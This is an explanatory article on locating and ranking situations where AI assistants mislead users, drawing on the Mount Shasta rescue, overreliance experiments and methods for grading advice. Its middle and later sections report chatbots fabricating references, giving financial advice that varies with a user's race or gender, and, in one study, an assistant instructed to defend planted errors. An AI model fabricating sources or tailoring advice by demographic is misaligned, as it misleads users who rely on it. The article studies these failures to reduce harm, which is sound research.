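# Finding and Flagging the Situations Where an AI Assistant Is Most Likely to Mislead Its User

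## When a wrong answer becomes a misled user

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers questions and gives advice in conversation. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text in a likely way. An assistant can be right on average and still go wrong in whole classes of situations, and users often can't tell from the answer itself. Many of these errors do little damage, because few people believe them or because little depends on them. Researchers try to find the situations in which people believe a wrong answer and are harmed by it, and to describe those situations in terms users can apply.

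In August 2026, three novice hikers used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta, a volcano of about 14,000 feet in northern California. They left camp at 3 a.m. with daypacks and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. On the way down, they lost the route in the dark, one injured a knee, and they spent the night in a steep canyon before rangers reached them. The county sheriff's statement, quoted in CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, calls their reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep" because it had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

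The sheriff's account doesn't establish how much that advice contributed. It mentions a planned eight-hour ascent but not where the figure came from. Engadget's *PSA* attributes it to Gemini, but the hikers may have supplied it themselves and asked only what to pack. An assistant that suggests sensible rations for a user's own eight-hour plan has answered a question with a false premise, which is a different failure from wrongly estimating eight hours for Shasta and calls for a different warning.

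There were other causes too. According to the Forest Service's account in FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, the group also planned with YouTube and a phone app, carried on after one of two parties they met had advised them to turn round, and lost their navigation when a phone died. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), the lead climbing ranger, Nick Meyers, said of Gemini's advice that "it wasn't terrible information" and put part of the blame on poor mountain sense. The climbers said they had relied too much on AI. None of these reports includes the conversation with Gemini, so we can't tell from them how much its advice contributed.

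An assistant's error harms someone in this way only if the user asks, the assistant is wrong, the user follows the answer, and following it has bad consequences. Meyers described two other incidents from the same year in which only some of these conditions were clearly met. One visitor had printed an AI-generated map that Meyers thought was very bad, but he did not say whether the visitor followed it. A woman was camping in a prohibited area because, she said, ChatGPT had told her she could. She asked, got a wrong answer and followed it, but nobody had to rescue her. It is fairly clear that the three climbers asked for advice, followed it and suffered bad consequences, but it is uncertain how wrong the advice was.

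Each condition is also a place to intervene. Developers can make wrong answers rarer by improving the assistant. Teaching and warning users doesn't change the answers, but is meant to make users less likely to follow the wrong ones.

Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer, whether or not it is right, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count handing over a task that one should have kept as overreliance. They stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not an attitude. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A survey that finds low trust in chatbots therefore does not show that people ignore what chatbots tell them.

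### Why average accuracy hides error regions

An error region, also called a "slice" in the technical literature, is a describable class of situations in which the assistant is wrong much more often than usual. A failure pattern describes such a region in words that a user could apply. An invented example is "the assistant underestimates how long a climb takes when the route has no marked trail".

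Researchers can find a region before anyone can describe it. They often search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. A program can search those numbers for places where failures are concentrated. The result is a group of similar-looking questions, which doesn't help a user, such as a hiker, until someone works out what the questions have in common.

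Average accuracy is a poor guide to where an assistant is likely to mislead its users, because frequent errors in a small region barely change it. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions, 200 of which fall in one region. If it gets half of those wrong and 96% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is 95.1%. The region lowers the average by less than one percentage point, so a developer who compares two versions by their averages could easily overlook it.

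Spot checks have the same problem. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a program that screens web pages for hate speech, which appears on 0.1% of pages or less. If the program errs on 5% of each kind of page (the rate that the paper's arithmetic implies), a checker who draws pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the program passed as harmless. The checker will also find around 1,000 harmless pages that the program flagged by mistake, which is the less serious kind of error.

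### Ranking regions by expected harm

Nobody can study or warn about every region, so a team needs some way of deciding which to take first. The four conditions translate directly into a product:

expected harm of a region = number of questions × chance of error × chance that the user follows a wrong answer × cost per followed error

The third factor concerns only wrong answers. If an assistant's wrong answers on some subject look odd, people may accept nine in ten of its answers overall and still catch most of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate for all answers would then be badly misleading.

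This example applies the formula to two classes of questions, using invented numbers. The assistant errs on 3% of questions overall, so both classes count as error regions.

| | Film trivia | Combining medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 2,000 | 150 |
| Chance of error | 20% | 8% |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 12 |
| Chance that the user follows a wrong answer | 90% | 70% |
| Followed errors | 360 | 8.4 |
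| Cost per followed error | 1 | 200 |
| Expected harm | 360 | 1,680 |

The medicines region has 12 errors to film trivia's 400, but it accounts for over four times as much expected harm. Film trivia would rank first on both coverage (the share of all the assistant's errors that fall inside a region) and error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones). A team trying to raise average accuracy would also start with film trivia. Correcting every film answer would raise accuracy across these 2,150 questions from about 81% to 99%, but 82% of the expected harm would remain. Correcting the medicines answers instead would remove that 82% while raising accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

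The ranking also stays the same when the inputs are off by a good deal. Medicines stay ahead until the harm per followed error drops below about 43, or until users follow fewer than 15% of the wrong answers. The totals mean little in themselves, so the formula is probably most useful for letting a team check whether any believable set of inputs would reverse the order.

Estimates of some factors are more believable than estimates of others. The number of questions is the easiest to estimate, at least for a company that has the logs and can sort them by subject, but outsiders have to guess.

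Estimating the chance of error requires someone to grade the answers, and rare errors need large samples. If 8% of answers about medicines are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 of them has roughly a one in five chance of finding no errors. For questions about relationships or careers, there may be no agreed right answer to grade against. A team also can't rely on users to report errors. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which the customer eventually reports, with a missed page of hate speech, which usually nobody reports. Bad advice from an assistant seems closer to the hate-speech case, since a user who never finds out that the advice was bad won't report it.

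The chance that users follow a wrong answer is even harder to measure. The classic experiment gives people one piece of advice and records whether they accept it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with an LLM rarely have a single moment of acceptance, because people accept one part of an answer, reject another, ask again, and may adopt a reply's framing even when they reject its recommendation. Agreement is also weak evidence that a user followed the answer, since the user may already have held the same wrong view. Some researchers therefore count only people who change their first answer to match the machine's. The Shasta climbers, too, might have packed just as lightly without any advice.

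The factors are not independent. Users may well check an answer about medicines more carefully than one about films because the stakes are higher, which is why the invented figures put the chance of following at 70% for medicines and 90% for films. Stakes can also affect reliance within a region. If users double-check the drug combinations that sound dangerous, multiplying the average chance of following by the average harm overstates the expected harm, and the team should split the region and calculate the parts separately.

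The harm figure is different because it is partly a value judgement. Setting it at 200 for medicines means treating one error that a user acts on as being as bad as 200 such errors about films, and no experiment can establish that. Studies can measure how often a given mistake leads to hospital, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a hospital stay against a lost pub quiz, and whether to count effects on other people, such as the rescue crews on Shasta. An average of 200 may also consist of 99 harmless outcomes and one with a harm of 20,000, which a small study would most likely miss. It seems best to publish the harm figures next to the ranking, so that readers who disagree can put in their own.

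The formula also leaves out users' rejection of good advice, which researchers call underreliance. In the invented example, 138 of the 150 answers about medicines are right, yet a warning that frightened users away from all of them would score as a success. Any decision about warnings has to weigh underreliance against the harm the warnings prevent.

There is little evidence on how much harm of this kind occurs in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known cases are often isolated, and they attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance. They may be right, but a lack of measurement is equally compatible with a small problem. News reports and incident databases do not help much in estimating frequency, because a case tends to reach them only when all four conditions have held and somebody has noticed.

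### Blind spots and unknown unknowns

The problem is older than chatbots. Attenberg and colleagues borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases in which a predictive model is confident and wrong, as against "known unknowns", where the model is unsure. Common practice was to have people check the cases on which the model was least certain, and so to look away from the confident errors. Their alternative was a game. They paid online workers up to 50 cents for a web page that fooled the hate-speech program, and paid more the more confident the program had been. Of the pages that workers submitted, 27% produced an error, against 9% in a sample drawn evenly across the program's confidence levels. A new model trained on the workers' finds could also learn to sort them fairly well, which suggests that they formed coherent areas and were not just oddities. (The 27% says nothing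 about how common such errors are, since the workers were hunting for them.)

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for finding a model's confident errors, the first as far as the researchers knew. In their example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white or brown cats learns to go by colour, and confidently labels a white dog a cat. The algorithm groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, attaches a short description to each group, and then assigns a limited number of human checks, returning more often to groups where it has already found errors. The designer chooses a "critical class" in which mistakes have serious consequences, so even this early work involved a judgement about harm. The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can tell the clusters apart. If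 the features can't do this, according to the paper, no algorithm would beat blind search. The experiments are a weak test of whether errors cluster, because in three of the four datasets the researchers created the gap themselves by removing particular groups from the training data.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) formally defined "blind spot" in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that learn to act in a simulator. Their example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. To the car, a road with an ambulance looks the same as a road without one, so it keeps driving. A situation, as the agent perceives it, is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look that way to the agent. The definition deliberately requires only one such situation. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial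 intelligence "blind spots"*, explains that if the car acts acceptably nine times out of ten, a majority vote over the human feedback would mark the situation as safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a blind spot and had the agent ask for help where it was high. They tested this in two game environments, with a simulated human giving the feedback.

These studies were mostly for the people who build and run a system, who can retrain it or switch it off for certain inputs. But the user usually decides whether to act on an assistant's answer, and the user sees fluent text without a list of the assistant's known weaknesses.

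### The order of the work

A team that wants to close that gap first estimates where people are likely to trust the assistant too much, so it knows which subjects to examine. It collects real advice on those subjects and grades it, often without an answer key. It then groups the errors into regions it can describe and searches for failures the collected cases missed. Some groups will be accidents of the sample, so the team tests each one on fresh cases before telling anybody about it. Finally, it teaches users the confirmed failure patterns before they start and warns them when a doubtful answer appears.

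## Predicting where users will trust the assistant too much

People ask an assistant about things they expect it to know, and they often base that expectation on a few earlier answers. A hiker who has had good packing lists from an assistant may then ask it how long a mountain takes to climb. To predict where an assistant will mislead people, a team needs to know what users believe about it as well as how accurate it is.

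### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this into a formula. An ordinary evaluation fixes a set of questions and averages the model's results over them:

accuracy on a fixed test = sum over questions of (question's share of the test) × (1 if the model gets it right, 0 if not)

In use, people choose the questions, and what they choose depends on the model:

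accuracy in use = sum over questions of (question's share of what people ask this model) × (1 if the model gets it right, 0 if not)

The difference in weights alone can reverse a comparison. In the paper's example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B gets everything right that A does, and more, so it can't score lower than A on any fixed test. A user who tries A soon sees its limits and keeps to arithmetic, while a user who tries B may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind (an invented number), A answers 100 and gets them all right, while B answers 300 and gets the 100 on single-variable calculus wrong. In use, B is 67% accurate and A is 100% accurate.

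Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that some choice of questions then produces such a reversal, but they don't show that real people choose questions that way. Despite B's lower accuracy in use, its user got 100 more right answers than A's user did, so B is the worse tool only if a wrong calculus answer does more harm than a right one does good.

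### How people generalize from one answer to another

The reversal depends on what people infer from the answers they have seen. The human generalization function describes how people who see an assistant succeed or fail on one question change their belief about how it will do on another.

To measure it, Vafa and colleagues showed participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participants then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, which range from school subjects and law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change participants' estimates, since seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, has little effect on what people expect of its arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model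 from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and sampled more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of any change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures don't measure how far beliefs moved. An assistant's visible mistakes may therefore partly protect its users, but in ordinary use people learn only from the mistakes they notice.

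People's generalizations were also fairly predictable. On 492 fresh pairs, BERT reached an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that changed beliefs than to a random pair that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A baseline that used only whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69, so a team can make somewhat useful predictions from correctness and subject labels, without the questions' text. The 0.81 is probably too high, because the test pairs came from those BERT had rated most and least likely to change beliefs.

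Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people misjudge where an AI will succeed because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, and its successes had no relation to how hard people found the problems. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw each result. The AI was far better on the hard problems (66% against 23%) and worse on the easy ones (66% against 78%), so the best policy was to give the AI the hard problems and the human the easy ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15%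 when it was presented as a black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people similarly expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This suggests that one place to look for overreliance is in questions that seem easier than ones the assistant has just answered well, like single-variable calculus in the example above.

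A newer experiment complicates the account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people reason as Dreyfuss and Raux propose, errors on easy diagrams should have lowered bids more, but the difference was small and not statistically significant (23 cents against 25).

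The bids also changed much less than the tool's success rate did. A 50-cent prize is worth 45 cents on average at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at a 50% rate, a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked gambling, so the gap isn't purely misjudgement. Still, it is some reason to doubt that users who see a few errors will correct their reliance by the right amount.

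### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched the models' results. For each question the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the estimated belief that it will be right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence, α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes are costly.

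That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. At the 99% threshold, the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, only 0.013 more than GPT-4. The beliefs were BERT's estimates, and each score came from 500 sampled pairs. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score is also almost entirely the average disbelief on the questions the model got wrong. People apparently gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions each failed. The researchers divide by the total weight, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for failing less often. The result suggests that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than a weak model's, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would mislead them more often.

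The ranking is out of date, since newer models have long replaced all eight. The 2026 experiments examine how people react to errors and don't score current models in this way. The general concern may well still apply, because a developer can make errors rarer without making the remaining ones easier to foresee.

### What people do with a wrong answer

People's beliefs about an assistant affect what they ask it, but they may still reject a particular answer once they see it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always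 got wrong.

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" and blank replies fell from 44% to 3% with the AI. In another, average self-reported confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows results from the second of these experiments, in which paid participants saw a reminder of the payment at every question and people with the AI could choose whether to consult it. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

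| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paying people made them more careful with the AI. They consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and answered somewhat more questions correctly. But three-quarters of their answers were still wrong, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for paid participants without the AI. Larger stakes might have a larger effect, but we can't tell how much larger from these experiments.

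The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in search engines. Without payment, 1% of people declined to answer when they had the AI, compared with 35% when they didn't. The share of right answers was 7% with the AI and 27% without it.

### What questions chosen for failure can show

Overreliance is hard to tell from good judgement because following advice is usually sensible when the adviser is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI fails. But a participant who had previously found assistants reliable on films had some reason to accept the suggestion, and accepting suggestions can be a reasonable policy even when it works badly on six hand-picked questions.

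The 9.2% therefore doesn't estimate how accurate people are with an assistant, and the researchers say they didn't intend it to. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed on one of the questions (which vehicle a character in an Italian comedy drives) but often got the others right. All three gave the correct team colours, for example. The experiments estimate one factor in the expected-harm formula, the chance that a user follows an answer given that it is wrong. They estimate it only for obscure film details, which most people know little about and lose little by getting wrong. The researchers expect the effect to extend to other subjects, but they haven't tested it on those subjects or with an AI that is usually right.

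A rough calculation shows how much the missing right answers matter. Suppose that when the AI is right, 90% of people end up with the right answer and 10% with a wrong one. On the unpaid figures in the table, the AI would then increase the number of right answers if it was right on more than about 22% of the questions, but it would reduce the number of wrong answers only if it was right on more than about 61%. Between those two rates, people would give more right answers and more wrong ones, because they almost stop saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer does much more damage than no answer, as with medicines, average accuracy could rise while users were worse off.

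### Measuring how often people follow wrong advice

Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had the AI with people who didn't. This measures the total effect of access, but it can't identify which people gave up a correct answer of their own. To identify them, a researcher can ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. With numerical answers, the usual measure is how far people move towards the adviser's answer. If a hiker guesses that a climb takes 14 hours, an assistant suggests 8 and the hiker settles on 12, the hiker has moved a third of the way. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, earlier research on human advice found an average shift of about a third.

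The weakness of this design is that asking for a first answer makes people think before they see the advice, which users of an assistant may not do. Even small additions to an experiment can affect the result. In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, unpaid people without the AI refused to answer only 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. The researchers suspected that asking for ratings had encouraged people to guess.

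Longer tasks need another method, because they have no single answer to change. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in the replies of an assistant built on GPT-4 and instructed it to defend them. Their 77 participants, recruited at two universities, did three tasks with it:

- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers compared each person's distance from an expert ranking with and without the assistant.
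- They summarized a 700-word scientific article. The score was the share of 11 planted errors that remained in the summary.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The score was the share of 20 planted errors, such as false admission prices, that remained in the plan.

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly which errors there were to catch. But someone who leaves a false detail out of a summary without noticing the error gets the same score as someone who spots it, so people can seem careful just because their summaries are short.

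Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and had a program group similar stretches of behaviour. In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and tended to read the task before turning to the assistant. In the ranking task, the low group read the assistant's answer and then finished the list on their own, while the high group went back to it for each item. When summarizing, the high group skimmed and then pasted long passages, while the low group edited particular places. Hesitation was a poor sign of checking, since some people with high overreliance paused for a long time and questioned the assistant, but then adopted its answer.

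A company could look for these signs in its own logs without knowing which answers were wrong. But it would be rash to treat them as a detector yet, because most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks and some were based on very few people. For example, the group that relied heavily on the assistant and kept going back to it had only seven people.

Logs of real conversations are much larger but contain much less about each user. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into accepting, checking ("What is your source?") and challenging ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of these replies.

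The other 71.3% should not be read as overreliance. The logs don't record whether the answers were right, and a user who looked something up elsewhere and found it correct would count as accepting. The figure also excludes the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it, and that may well be the one the user acted on. One person reviewed the program's sorting, but only for replies it had labelled as checking or challenging, so nobody knows how many such replies it missed.

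The differences between topics are more useful, though they also need careful interpretation. Biswas and Lin identified the 10% of longer conversations in which users checked and challenged the assistant most. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Users may be more vigilant about technical advice, or they may object more often because code that doesn't run immediately reveals a wrong answer, while a weak paragraph has no such test. If the second explanation is right, the topics to worry about are those in which users rarely object because they rarely discover the assistant's mistakes.

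Users also had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% figure comes from a word-matching method that overcounts.

### Ranking topics by the gap between belief and accuracy

A team can decide which topics to examine first by combining these methods to estimate the gap between how often users think the assistant is right on a topic and how often it actually is.

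Guessing whether users will trust an assistant too much or too little is risky. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "over-perception" for the belief that an AI's scale improves its performance on a task more than it does. The same paper cites experiments from 2019 in which consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they saw as subjective, even where algorithms often did better than people. Users may therefore trust the same assistant too much on some topics and too little on others.

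The following procedure is a proposal that draws on these studies, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Draw real questions from each topic, in the proportions in which users ask them. A standard test would bring back the fixed weights that Vafa and colleagues warn against.
2. Show the questions to typical users without the answers, and ask how likely the assistant is to get each one right. Paying for accurate predictions should discourage careless ones. Some participants should first see a few of the assistant's good answers on related topics, because that is how users form their beliefs in practice.
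3. Grade the assistant's answers to the same questions.
4. Subtract actual accuracy from average belief, and separately work out the average belief on the questions that the assistant got wrong.
5. For the topics with the largest gaps, run a small experiment in which people see the wrong answers and can accept, reject or check them.

Step 4 needs two numbers because an average can hide whether people doubt the right questions, as these invented figures show.

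| | Opening hours | Visa rules | Unit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief that the assistant is right | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 70% | 98% |
| Gap (percentage points) | +15 | +15 | −8 |
| Average belief on the questions it got wrong | 84% | 60% | 88% |

Opening hours and visa rules have the same gap, but opening hours should come first because users have almost no idea which of those answers are wrong, while they already doubt the assistant on many of the visa questions it fails. Unit conversion comes last because, although users would probably believe the errors, only two in every hundred answers are wrong.

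The sample has to be large enough to rank topics reliably. With 100 graded answers and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. This is enough to distinguish a 15-point gap from zero but not from a 10-point gap, so the team should treat topics with similar gaps as tied and order them by the number of questions and how serious an error would be.

The experiment in step 5 checks whether people act on what they believe about the assistant's accuracy. They may expect it to be right about visas and still check the embassy's website, or doubt it and follow it anyway to save time. The ranking will also go out of date, because a new model can suddenly change the assistant's accuracy while users may still rely on what they learned from the old one. The team should therefore repeat at least steps 2 to 4 after each major release.

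## Collecting real advice and grading it without an answer key

Grading the assistant's answers is one line of that procedure, but it takes most of the labour. A team has to choose which questions to grade, then decide what counts as a bad answer to questions such as whether to leave a job or how to prepare to climb a mountain.

### Where the cases come from

Experts can write the questions, testers can design questions that provoke errors, or the team can sample real conversations.

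Expert-written questions cover a subject evenly, and the experts can write the marking scheme at the same time. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, for example, put 60 standardized questions about painful diabetic nerve damage to five chatbots. Such a set is good for comparing assistants because they all answer the same questions. But an assistant's error rate on these questions matches its error rate in real use only if the experts correctly guessed what patients ask and how they word it.

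Some researchers get closer to real use by collecting the public's own words. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, submitted 15 unaltered search terms from Google Trends to four chatbots. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) collected health questions that university staff and students asked at an event, some about their own conditions. The public's wording keeps the vagueness that experts tend to edit out. But search terms lack the back-and-forth of a conversation, and people at a campus event may not ask what they would ask in private.

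Questions designed to provoke errors are an easy way to show that a failure exists, but they don't measure how common it is, because the failure rate depends on the tester's skill as much as on the assistant. If a provoked failure looks serious, the team can search its logs for real questions of the same kind. It can postpone work on failures that only a tester would trigger.

To estimate how common a failure is, the team needs a random sample of real conversations. The trouble is that the subjects with the highest stakes may be rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's conversations are about medicines. A random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to learn anything from. The team can instead grade 200 conversations about medicines and 200 about everything else, and then weight the results. If 8% of the first group and 3% of the second contain an error, the overall rate is

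0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.1%

Simply pooling the 400 would give 5.5%, because the sample contains far more medicine questions than users ask.

Asking the same question many times doesn't make up for having few questions. *Beyond Simulations*, a study of AI for mental health, asked each of four models 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times per question, which produced 12,000 responses. The repetitions show precisely how each model handles those 30 questions, including how much its answers vary, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle other questions.

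### Marking advice that has no single right answer

Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain and avoid. Experts write the rubric before they see any answers. It works best when it separates different kinds of faults. Suppose a user says they are planning an eight-hour climb of Mount Shasta and asks what to pack. An answer could go wrong in several ways (the examples are invented).

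| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | The answer promises running water all the way up |
| Omission | The packing list has no headlamp |
| Missing question | The assistant never asks whether the user has climbed on snow |
| False balance | The answer treats carrying one litre of water as a reasonable alternative to the rangers' advice |
| Accepted false premise | The assistant packs for eight hours without querying the figure |

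With a single overall mark, four paragraphs of good advice can make up for one dangerous sentence. Separate marks also help later, when the team describes the failure to users, because the marks show whether users should check what the assistant says about water or tell it how experienced they are.

The diabetes study scored answers separately for safety, accuracy, agreement with medical guidelines, and how easily a patient could act on them. Each question had six elements that a good answer should cover, and the guideline score was the percentage covered. To judge whether a patient could act on the answer, graders applied up to seven yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers had decided beforehand which applied to each question. Fixing such details in advance makes graders less likely to lower their standards for a fluent answer.

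Scoring only false statements can reward an assistant for saying less. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek consistently supplied references, but between 10% and 58% of them were fabricated, depending on the model and question set. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Omitting references avoids fabricated ones but leaves the user with no sources to check.

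An assistant's failure to ask a necessary question is probably the hardest fault to grade, because the answer may contain no error. The grader has to work out which facts about the user would change the advice, and check whether the user gave them or the assistant asked for them. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking for advice on spending and investing. The advice improved when the researchers used more structured prompts, so some of the assistant's apparent errors may come from what users leave out.

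Experts may never agree on the right answer to some questions, such as whether someone should leave a partner. But they can agree that an assistant that has heard only one side of the story shouldn't call the partner a narcissist. For such questions, graders can assess how the assistant reached its advice, and the team can separately report the answers that experts still disagree on.

A convenient way to grade advice is to use a ready-made questionnaire. DISCERN, a common one, scores written information about treatment choices on criteria such as clear aims and sources. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires of this kind to grade answers about a hormonal cause of high blood pressure. They warn that a better score doesn't establish greater factual accuracy, and most of their questions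 weren't about treatment.

A tester can find some errors without an answer key by asking for the same advice twice and changing only a detail that shouldn't matter. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. According to OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026), researchers at the University of Georgia and the University of Rome found that recommendations from seven chatbots varied significantly with the user's race or gender. This check misses errors that the assistant makes consistently.

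For questions about money, researchers can sometimes compute a benchmark. In the MIT Sloan experiment, researchers modelled how people's incomes, jobs, investments and taxes typically develop over a lifetime, and used the model to define good decisions. The chatbots sensibly told people to save while working and draw the savings down in retirement. They were worse at adjusting to a shock such as unemployment, and they let portfolios drift instead of restoring the intended mix of investments. These findings are already close to a failure pattern that users could watch for, though they depend on the model's assumptions.

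### Checking the graders

Two graders can agree most of the time by luck. If each calls 10% of answers unsafe at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore report a statistic such as kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Graders who agreed on 90% of the answers in this example would have a kappa of only 0.44. The five reviewers in the diabetes study reached 0.874 on safety, using a version of the statistic for more than two graders. This high value suggests that detailed criteria can make judgements of advice repeatable, but the judgements could still be wrong, since graders with the same training may overlook the same things.

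Extra graders don't enlarge the sample either. *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* had three evaluators rate answers to 20 questions, and its main analysis compared the chatbots question by question. Three ratings of the same answer tend to be similar, so counting them as three observations would make the results look more certain than they are.

Ideally, graders wouldn't know who wrote an answer, but this is difficult to arrange. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice on medicines from physicians and a chatbot, and its three evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers in 69, 70 and 70 cases out of 70. They may have recognized them by length, as the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had a median of 77.

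An answer's length can also affect its marks. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* applied one scoring scheme to answers about weight-loss surgery from experts and from chatbots as old as ChatGPT-3.5. Graders marked 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, against 5.4% of the chatbots'. "Incorrect" included leaving out key information, so experts may have lost marks for being brief. Still, an assistant's error rate means little until someone has also graded the people users would otherwise ask.

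Experts can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so large studies use another LLM as the grader. Its errors can distort a count badly when the fault is rare. If people have graded a sample of the same answers, the team can correct for this:

true share of bad answers = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

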